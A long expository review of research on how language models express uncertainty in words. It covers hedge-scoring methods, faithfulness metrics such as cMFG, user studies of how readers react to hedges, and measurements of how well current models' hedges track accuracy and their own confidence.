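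In one study, GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. Each model wrote ten sentences per level for each question, which gave 40,000 sentences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated 10,000 of these from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

The ratings were noisy, even though each survey contained five test items to catch careless workers. Some people gave 100 to a sentence that refused to answer, although the instructions were to give 0. Tao and colleagues therefore identified workers who rated refusals correctly and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each confidence level. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that mean, which left 12,762 ratings. The final benchmark contains the 1,622 sentences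 that still had at least three ratings, and treats each sentence's average rating as its correct score.

They then trained a scorer from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on rated sentences left out of the benchmark because they had too few valid ratings. Its mean squared error on the benchmark was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5's typical error was about 14 points when asked directly for a score, and about 17 with the prompt from the earlier work. The scorer also runs in about a second on an ordinary computer, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

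The filter probably explains part of this advantage. It removed the three quarters of ratings furthest from the typical value for each level, and the scorer, unlike GPT-5, was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter. The filter also removed real disagreement along with careless ratings. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and that a distribution might represent a hedge better than an average does. The benchmark also has only 64 sentences written to express high confidence.

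### Rewriting an answer to match a target confidence

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes each hedge with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means readers agree more closely. A phrase with α = 14 and β = 6 has a mean of 0.7, and about two thirds of readers would put it between 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, the mean is still 0.7, but readings scatter over almost the whole scale.

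Language models supply the phrases for the method's lexicon of hedges, and another model adds each phrase to 20 neutral sentences, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each. The researchers fit a Beta distribution to the resulting ratings, up to 180 per phrase.

With the lexicon in place, the method processes an answer as follows:

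1. It estimates confidence in the answer. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times and another model groups the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers say that Lise Meitner died in Stockholm, then α = 14 and β = 6.
2. It corrects the mean with a curve fitted to questions with known answers (Platt scaling). If the curve maps a mean of 0.7 to 0.5, the new values are α = 10 and β = 10, because the sum stays the same.
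3. It looks up the 30 phrases whose means are closest to 0.5. From these it picks the five whose whole distributions are most similar to the target.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases, perhaps as "Lise Meitner may have died in Stockholm".

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on short answers from five open models, using multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and questions about popular misconceptions. When confidence came from repeated sampling, the method reduced a version of ECE for distributions by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. The reduction was still 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction curve on one dataset and used it on another. The method also did better than either asking the model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the target distribution without suggested phrases.

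Their other measure, Faithfulness Divergence, estimates how much a reader would have to revise a belief after learning the truth, and gives errors more weight when readers agree closely. It fell by 66% on two of the datasets but by only 22% on the multiple-choice questions. Despite its name, it compares hedges with the truth, not with the model's own certainty.

No people took part in these tests. The three models that rated phrases for the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers, so the method was fitted to the ratings of the same models that evaluated it. Their ratings correlated well with Tao and colleagues' human ratings (0.85, where 1 means identical rankings), but the models' prompt included human ratings of common phrases from the same research. Three models rating a sentence three times may also disagree much less than human readers do.

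Matching the spread of a hedge is questionable too when confidence comes from repeated sampling, because α + β always equals the number of answers sampled, 20, which is unrelated to how readers interpret a phrase. In a long answer, each claim would also need its own estimate, lookup and rewrite.

### What readers do with a hedge

A hedge is useful only if it changes what people believe or check. Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 0% of the time when it opened with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance.

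Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

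| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI.

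The researchers assigned the hedges in this experiment at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. The results are therefore little evidence of how useful hedges are when they mark the answers more likely to be wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were right about equally often when the AI's answer was hedged (76%) and when it wasn't (74%). The hedges apparently made them more careful in general, which helps when half of an AI's answers are wrong. With an AI that is nearly always right, the same caution could lower accuracy.

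A more recent study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), tested showing readers confidence for parts of an answer. It gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. A control group saw no uncertainty information. Other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by how low a probability the model had assigned them.

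Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 65.7% in the control group and between 61.7% and 64.8% in the others. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. Scores for each step, the format closest to claim-by-claim confidence, did not change agreement, but people who saw them checked the answers less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and made fewer web searches.

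This result is worrying because claim-level confidence is supposed to direct readers to check the doubtful claims. Readers who treat the scores as a substitute for checking need them to be reliable, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that theirs were overconfident. But the formats differed in more than the unit of text. The step scores came in an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which may have looked so thorough that readers saw no need to search.

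In the largest of these studies, the confidence shown with an answer had little effect on people's opinions of it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about sources. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high confidence at 3.77 and those with low confidence at 3.62. A label beneath a finished answer probably has less influence because people also judge how convincing the answer is by itself. People who later learned that an answer was wrong lost more trust if it had come with high confidence. The study measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

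### Numbers or words?

Numbers are clearly better than hedges for a program, because it can use them without a lexicon or a judge. They seem about as easy as hedges for models to learn. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge, it scored 0.81 for faithfulness, compared with 0.78 for the version that used words.

For human readers, the choice between percentages and labels such as "high confidence" is less clear. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages led to slightly less trust than labels did. Less trust is not necessarily worse, since many of the answers were wrong.

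The interviews also showed that a number can be ambiguous. Some people took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. If each claim has its own number, readers are much less likely to take it as the share of the answer that is accurate, but they could still think that 85% means the claim was checked. A short explanation of the numbers next to the answer would help.

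Hedges do not suggest more precision than a model has. If a model's stated confidence moves by several points when someone rephrases the prompt, two digits are too precise. But different readers take the same hedge to mean different probabilities. Publishing a guide to what each hedge means is not enough, because people often ignore such guidelines, as *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes. Adding a number in brackets, as in "probably (70%)", shows readers what the hedge means as they read it, though a page full of these would be tiring to read. It may be enough to mark only the doubtful claims.

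Researchers who evaluate hedged text can at least test how much their results depend on the mapping from hedges to probabilities by scoring the same answers with two different mappings. If the method that scores better changes with the mapping, the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Researchers can also skip the mapping and measure what readers predict after reading the text, as Band and colleagues do.

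## Should a hedge match the facts or the model's own belief?

Suppose a model writes that Lise Meitner "probably" died in Stockholm, and "probably" conveys 70% confidence. The hedge is factually calibrated if about 70% of the claims hedged this way are true. It is faithfully calibrated if the model's own certainty, or intrinsic confidence, is 70%. This would be the case if the model named Stockholm in 14 of 20 further answers and a different city in the other six. The hedge would then be faithful even though the claim is false, since Meitner died in Cambridge.

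Factual calibration applies only to groups of claims, because a single claim is either true or false and can't show whether 70% was the right confidence. Faithful calibration gives each claim its own target, the "belief" behind it, which is usually just the model's tendency to give the same answer again.

### Scoring faithfulness

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva score an answer as follows:

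faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, judging only by its wording. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of 20 further answers that contradict the claim. A language model judges both.

For example, a model might answer, "Lise Meitner was a physicist. She probably died in Stockholm." If none of 20 samples contradicts the first claim and six contradict the second, both gaps are 0 and the score is 1. Without "probably", the second gap is 0.3 and the score falls to 1 − (0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.85. Hedging the first claim would also lower the score, so the measure penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

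Only a contradiction lowers a claim's intrinsic confidence. "Hawaii" does not contradict "Honolulu, Hawaii", so confidence doesn't drop just because some samples are more detailed. In long answers, a sample that leaves a claim out doesn't contradict it either, so a detail that appears in four of 20 biographies and is missing from the other 16 still gets an intrinsic confidence of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a verdict of "n/a" as half a contradiction. If the judge gives that verdict for all 16 samples that omit the detail, its confidence is 0.6.

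### From single answers to a dataset

A model that is usually confident can get a high plain average of these scores without ever hedging. If its mean intrinsic confidence is 0.9, it scores 0.9. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the scores within each group, and then average the ten results with equal weight. As with the scores for metacognitive prompts above, a perfect match gives 1 and a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

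Papers that use cMFG usually give 0.5 as the score for hedges unrelated to intrinsic confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but unrelated hedges can score higher. The values below follow from the cMFG formula when a model's intrinsic confidence covers the whole scale.

| Stated confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Equal to intrinsic confidence | 1 |
| 60% for every claim | 0.74 |
| A random number between 0% and 100% | 0.67 |
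| 100% for every claim | 0.5 |
| The exact reverse of intrinsic confidence | 0.5 |

A model that says 60% about everything gets a good cMFG score because 60% is never very far from its intrinsic confidence. Exactly reversed hedges score 0.5, not the 0 that Eikema and colleagues describe, and no choice of wording can score below 0.25. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that hedges match intrinsic confidence, unless a correlation shows that the two also rise and fall together.

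Models that use only part of the confidence scale can also score too low. Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, and its hedges match it perfectly. Six of the ten groups are then empty. If researchers give each empty group a score of 0.5, the model scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

For this reason, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use a revised measure, cMFG*. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, also uses it. cMFG* puts the same number of answers in every group and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers. This averages evenly over the range that the model uses, and the perfectly faithful model gets 1.

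The drawback is that the baseline now depends on the model's range. A model that never hedges scores roughly the midpoint of its range, which is 0.8 if the range runs from 0.6 to 1. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reported a cMFG of 0.54 and a cMFG* of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of that difference may come from the baseline. It would help if papers also reported what each model would score without hedges.

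### Three test cases

Suppose a model says in all 20 samples that Meitner shared Hahn's Nobel Prize, which is a misconception. Its intrinsic confidence is 100%, so the faithful wording is "certainly", and a reader who trusts it will believe something false. A factual target lowers the confidence, but how far depends on how well the model can distinguish this claim from true ones it is equally sure of. If 85% of the claims it always repeats are true, it could be calibrated by giving them all 85% confidence, including this one.

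Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a similar case in favour of faithfulness. A model trained on conspiracy channels may be very confident of a falsehood, and if it wrote "I'm really not sure", it would misrepresent its own confidence. That is a fair point about the model's honesty, but it does little to help a reader who ends up believing the falsehood.

Repeated errors are common on at least some tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak relationship between models' agreement with themselves and their accuracy. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which error detectors based on disagreement did worse than chance on repeated errors. This is almost inevitable, since such errors involve little disagreement.

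Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. These studies used benchmark questions, so the share of repeated errors could be quite different for claims in a biography.

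Suppose a model correctly writes that Meitner left Germany in 1938, but eight of 20 samples give other years. Its intrinsic confidence is 60%, and the faithful hedge is "likely". Factual calibration doesn't require certainty about every true claim. If 60% of the claims with this much disagreement are true, "likely" is both faithful and factually calibrated. If 90% are true, the faithful hedge is too weak, and readers will waste time checking these claims.

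Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, even when the model knows the facts. If asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, a model may give the date of the premiere in some samples and the general release in others. "Possibly on 4 November 2001" could be a faithful hedge, but "it premiered on 4 November 2001" is more useful and needs no hedge.

Model A in the first section is right 60% of the time and says 60% about everything. If its intrinsic confidence varies, the faithfulness score reveals a problem that ECE misses, since a claim the model repeats in every sample has a gap of 0.4 between intrinsic and stated confidence. But the Brier score and AUROC reveal the problem too, so the example is an argument against relying on ECE, not against factual targets in general. If the model's intrinsic confidence were 60% for every claim, its answers would be perfectly faithful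 but just as uninformative.

### The case for faithfulness

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim to make models' hedges faithful as well as to increase models' knowledge. Their first premise is that models can't separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to withhold only the false ones. In the studies they review, AUROC on factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85, and one study found 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies by GPT-4o-mini.

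In one simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25% of questions wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers to 5% of all questions by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even then, about one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and this loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

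Hedging avoids this loss if only confident errors count as hallucinations. Suppose a model has 60% intrinsic confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. To avoid errors, it would have to withhold them all, but if it can hedge, it may offer them all as "likely". Hedging does not prevent errors that the model makes with full confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias call these "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

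The third premise is that faithfulness is attainable because the hedge only has to match something inside the model. A model can be in the same internal state for a true claim and a false one, in which case no training will teach it to tell them apart. But the consistency of its answers depends only on its weights and the prompt. Researchers can estimate that consistency by sampling, without a fact-checker, and hedges could in principle match it perfectly.

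For hedges to match a model's own belief, the model must have a single confidence signal, because a hedge can't match two signals that disagree. It must also be able to access that signal while writing. Kumaran and colleagues give this some support with evidence that a confidence signal forms during answering. But Gani and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence for the same reasoning texts in several ways and got conflicting results. The decisiveness of a text had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate from word probabilities, but only 0.10 with one from repeated sampling. The conflict may be smaller for simple facts, since a date of birth is easier to resample than a long solution to a hard problem.

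Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that a model might learn to imitate faithful hedging by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its own uncertainty. They limit their argument to short factual questions, though they suggest that hedging a specific date could be useful in a long text.

The argument is weaker against factual calibration than against the goal of eliminating errors. Factual calibration doesn't require a model to eliminate errors either. It can often be achieved with the same internal signal, by fitting a correction curve to checked claims.

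Yona, Aharoni and Geva object to factual calibration because a model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally, which would make the hedges useless. They are right, but faithful hedges, which follow the model's intrinsic confidence, wouldn't help readers in that situation either. If that confidence is unrelated to truth, the hedges will vary from claim to claim without indicating which claims are true. Factually calibrated hedges can also vary when intrinsic confidence is related to truth.

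### The case for factual targets

A model's belief matters to readers mainly as evidence about the facts. Suppose that checking a claim takes a reader one minute and relying on a false claim wastes five. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 20%. If the model has 95% intrinsic confidence in a group of claims but only 70% of them are true, a reader who trusts hedges that match the model's confidence won't check the claims, and will lose an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes per claim instead of the one minute that checking takes.

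Readers are also unlikely to interpret a hedge as a report about the model. The faithfulness score defines decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to the claim being true, then compares it with how consistently the model answers. An answer with a perfect score will therefore mislead readers whenever consistency and accuracy differ.

Yona, Geva and Matias propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and they think users could act on this whether or not the model is right. They compare the model to a doctor, whom people trust for distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis. But people trust a doctor's confident diagnoses because these are usually correct, so a doctor who reliably repeated a wrong diagnosis would not deserve that trust.

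Faithfulness has a practical advantage where facts are hard to check. Training on factual labels teaches the model the checker's mistakes, which can be frequent, as the VERISCORE results showed. Some obscure subjects may have no good source to check against. Intrinsic confidence is also useful for other things, such as choosing what to look up when the model has a search tool.

### When the targets coincide

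When a model's intrinsic confidence is factually calibrated, so that 70% of the claims with 70% intrinsic confidence are true, any faithful hedge is also factually calibrated. A factually calibrated hedge may still be unfaithful, because a model whose claims are true 60% of the time can say 60% about all of them while its intrinsic confidence varies.

The gap between the two targets depends partly on training. Yona, Geva and Matias cite evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text, and that later training makes them overconfident. A chat model may therefore need more correction than the pretrained model it came from.

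Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reward their models for hedges that match the facts and for hedges that match the model's own belief, and say that which should take priority depends on the application. For long factual answers, matching the facts should come first. The model's intrinsic confidence is still a sensible starting point, and checking a few hundred claims from the intended subject will show how well it predicts accuracy. If claims with 95% intrinsic confidence are true only 70% of the time, the hedge should convey 70%.

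## How well do existing models' hedges track accuracy and belief?

Most language models have not been specially trained to state their confidence in each claim. The evidence on their long answers comes mainly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Studies from 2026 cover newer models, but nearly all of those studies use short answers.

### Hedging in long answers

Comparing how well models hedge in long answers is hard because each model chooses what to write about. When asked to introduce *The Godfather*, one model may describe the plot and another the awards. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions that list what the answer must cover, such as the film's director, running time and awards. Each aspect also has its own short question, with a correct answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000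 short ones, about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

The test first establishes what a model knows by asking each short question five times. If all five answers are wrong, the aspect counts as unknown to that model, and otherwise it counts as known. The model then answers the long question, with an instruction to express uncertainty about any aspect it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each aspect of the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Five measures follow. One is factual accuracy, as in LoGU, and the others are:

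- Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedged aspects that are unknown.
- The known-to-correct rate is the share of known aspects that the model states correctly.
- The unknown-to-uncertain rate is the share of unknown aspects that the model hedges.
- Expression accuracy is the share of all aspects that are either known and stated correctly, or unknown and hedged.

The table shows the results for long answers. The first column of figures is not in the paper but can be calculated from the last three measures. It gives a range for two models because their long and short answers imply different values.

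| Model | Aspects that are unknown | Unknown aspects hedged | Hedged aspects that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 2.1% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13–25% | 1.0% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20–26% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 1.1% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 0.8% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 2.2% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27% | 1.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 4.0% | 58% |
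| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 2.8% | 44% |

No model hedged more than 6% of its unknown aspects, even though all were prompted to hedge. The few hedges were also poorly placed. Hedging at random would give a model an uncertain accuracy equal to its share of unknown aspects, and most models scored only slightly higher. GPT-4 hedged the largest share of its unknown aspects, but its hedges were no better placed than random ones. Llama 3 70B's hedges beat chance by the most, but it hardly ever hedged.

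Uncertain accuracy is a little unfair to the models. An aspect counts as known even if only one of the five short answers is right, so a sensible hedge on a fact the model usually gets wrong counts as a mistake. This problem doesn't affect the unknown-to-uncertain rates, which are low even though they cover facts that the model got wrong all five times.

Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat. With ten of them, Llama 3 8B hedged 12.5% of the unknown aspects instead of 1.1%, and 64% of its hedges were on unknown aspects, but its known-to-correct rate fell from 82% to 76%. When the model drafted and then revised its answer, it hedged about as many unknown aspects (12.4%), but only 37% of its hedges were on unknown aspects, no better than chance. Mistral 7B gained less from examples, hedging 7.0% of the unknown aspects.

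### Confidence through an answer

Models are more informative when asked about each claim separately. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, seven open models rated, on a scale of 0 to 10, their confidence in the claims from their own long answers. For biographies, ECE was between 0.27 and 0.45 for the smallest model of each family and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the largest. The ranking of claims improved less with size, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 for the smallest models and 0.71 to 0.73 for the largest.

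On LongFact, the set of questions about 38 topics, Llama 3 8B's ratings had a low ECE of 0.035, but their AUROC was 0.67, lower than on biographies. As with Model A, the ratings probably matched the average accuracy without identifying many of the errors.

Counting how many additional samples support a claim gave better rankings of biography claims, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 for all seven models. For Llama 3 8B, a weighted average of this measure and the model's rating, with weights that depended on how much the two disagreed, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 and cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.04. A model's rating therefore contains some information about accuracy that is missing from its consistency across samples.

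The study also divided each answer's claims, in order, into five equal parts. When the models judged their own claims, their average confidence fell as the answer went on. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that later claims in a biography are more often wrong. Confidence based on repeated samples was lowest in the middle. The suggested reason is that answers open and close with general statements, such as "made a significant impact", which recur in many samples, while the middle contains specific details that vary. A high sample-based score near the end may therefore reflect a vague claim that is easy to repeat.

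### How far short answers are a guide

UNCLE's paired questions also show that a model can hedge much more in short answers than in long ones. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B hedged 86% of unknown aspects in short answers, compared with 12.5% in long ones. But it hedged about four fifths of all the short questions and correctly answered only 23% of the known ones, so it was no better at telling known from unknown. Mistral 7B hedged 58% of unknown aspects in short answers and 7% in long ones.

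A model's hedging rate in short answers is therefore a poor guide to its hedging rate in a biography. Failures to tell right answers from wrong ones probably carry over better, because a model that can't do this for a single claim is unlikely to manage it for 35 claims while also writing a coherent text.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, the most recent test of unprompted hedging, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) collected short answers to 142 factual questions from five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a useful warning. But the models hedged too rarely for hedges to separate right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.56).

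The models also answered a version of each question with the key information removed. For instance, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39% for the full questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers, compared with 22% for the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

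The method probably made the models look worse, because the prompt asked for concise answers, which discourages hedging, and the raters did not count "likely" as a hedge. They were also unsure what counted as a hedge, and their agreement on hedging was only moderate until they reread the definitions and scored it again.

### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

A model could be wrong about the facts but still report its own certainty accurately. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the LOVEC team) tested whether 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families report their certainty accurately. In eight of the ten tasks, the model chose among fixed options, for example whether a sentence is grammatical. The model gave its answer with a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that number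 with the probability the model had assigned to the chosen option.

Across individual answers, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.135. When the researchers first averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Averages can correlate even when the scores don't help a reader decide which answers to check. This can happen if one model is more confident than another by both measures but gives nearly every answer 9 out of 10.

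Models with more varied scores tended to have higher correlations, but their scores were also further from the internal probabilities. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, had a slightly higher correlation than their base models (0.17 against 0.12), though this difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29 against 0.19.

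Criticism, praise and irrelevant text in the prompt all raised the models' stated confidence and lowered its correlation with the internal probability. Telling a model to base its score on the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

Even weakly aligned scores can be useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by that answer's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%.

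The internal probability is an imperfect measure of certainty. In instruction-tuned models it is often close to 1 for most answers, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to match. The other two tasks required written answers, so the researchers compared stated confidence with how much five sampled answers varied in meaning. The match was closer for trivia questions than for questions in a conversation about a passage, where an answer can take more forms. Claims in a biography are more like answers to the trivia questions, but they do not appear one at a time.

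### Does a hedge mean the same thing each time?

Studies of faithful calibration usually interpret a hedge as a human reader would. A model might instead use hedges in its own consistent way, such as writing "perhaps" when it is 80% sure. A reader who knew this could still infer the model's confidence from the hedge. Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets (*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*).

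They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and estimated its intrinsic confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling. A hedge's "marker internal confidence" is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it. Sentences without a hedge, as a group, get a value in the same way.

These values were fairly stable within a dataset. GPT-5's values from one part of a dataset predicted its confidence in sentences from another part with an average error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different dataset. The error rose for all 13 models, though only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

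Some of this shift would occur even if a model followed a fixed rule, such as writing "probably" whenever its confidence is between 50% and 90%. Most of these cases may be near 90% on easy questions and near 50% on hard ones, so the average confidence behind the word would change. The cross-dataset errors are therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem.

A clearer problem is that the hedges varied little. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the values within a dataset was about 16% of their mean. If the mean were 0.7, most hedges would lie between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure was only 8%, so its better stability partly reflects how similar its hedges already were. The models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1, so there were large differences in confidence for the hedges to express.

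Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order on different datasets, largely because unhedged sentences kept the same place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. For most of these models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

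Metacognitive prompts had improved faithfulness scores in MetaFaith, but in the four models that Liu and Cohan tested with such a prompt, the confidence behind different hedges became even more similar. A prompt can evidently make wording sound more appropriate to a human judge without making the model's choice of hedge more precise.

These answers were short, and the study excluded sentences with more than one hedge. In long texts, writers also vary their phrases for style, so differences between hedges could be even less reliable.

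### Frontier models

Proprietary models have not been much more faithful than small open ones. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues gave three proprietary models a metacognitive prompt and measured their faithful calibration on ten datasets with cMFG*, the version of the faithfulness score adjusted to each model's range of confidence. They also tested two small models with and without the prompt.

| Model | Average cMFG* | Accuracy |
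|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, metacognitive prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, metacognitive prompt | 0.66 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, metacognitive prompt | 0.70 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, metacognitive prompt | 0.63 | 51% |

With similar prompting, GPT-5 scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B, although its answers were more than twice as likely to be right. On PopQA, GPT-5 scored 0.50, which a model could also get by never hedging. Every average in the table is below the 0.74 that a model could get by always saying 60%, so none is good evidence that the hedges track the model's certainty.

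GPT-5's intrinsic confidence did not predict accuracy very well either. Its Brier score was 0.19, while always stating the model's average accuracy of 69% would have scored 0.21. Even hedges that matched this confidence perfectly would have been only slightly better than a constant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding scores were 0.15 and 0.17.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores describe an earlier generation. The scores also come mostly from questions with a single answer, and the prompts were chosen to help the models. The same models might hedge less when given an ordinary request for a biography.

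### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before its answer, which gives it many chances to express doubt. Gani and colleagues used problems in mathematics, science and law to test whether this doubt is faithful. Their most direct comparison was between two small models and versions of those models that other researchers had further trained on reasoning examples.

The trained versions wrote much less decisively. On graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, as its steps came to contain much more hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence, estimated from its activations and word probabilities, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The cMFG* score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with a fall from 0.88 to 0.64.

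The high scores before reasoning training are somewhat suspect. Qwen2.5 7B had an average decisiveness of 0.96 and an average internal confidence of 0.91, so it could score well by always sounding certain. Reasoning training removed this easy match between decisiveness and confidence, so the drop in the score doesn't prove that the model had previously been good at expressing doubt. The drop does show that phrases such as "wait, let me check" are weak evidence of low internal confidence. They may be part of how the model has learned to search for a solution.

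On average, metacognitive prompts left the faithfulness of reasoning models almost unchanged. The source of the training examples mattered more. On a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.79 for faithfulness, while Qwen3 8B, which shares its base model, scored 0.55. Both scores use word probabilities to measure internal confidence.

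All of these figures are for reasoning steps, not factual claims. A step such as "try substituting x = 2" is neither true nor false, and many users read only the final answer. The results are a reason not to treat hesitation in a reasoning trace as a confidence score, but we can infer little from them about hedges in a finished biography.

### Verbal uncertainty inside the model

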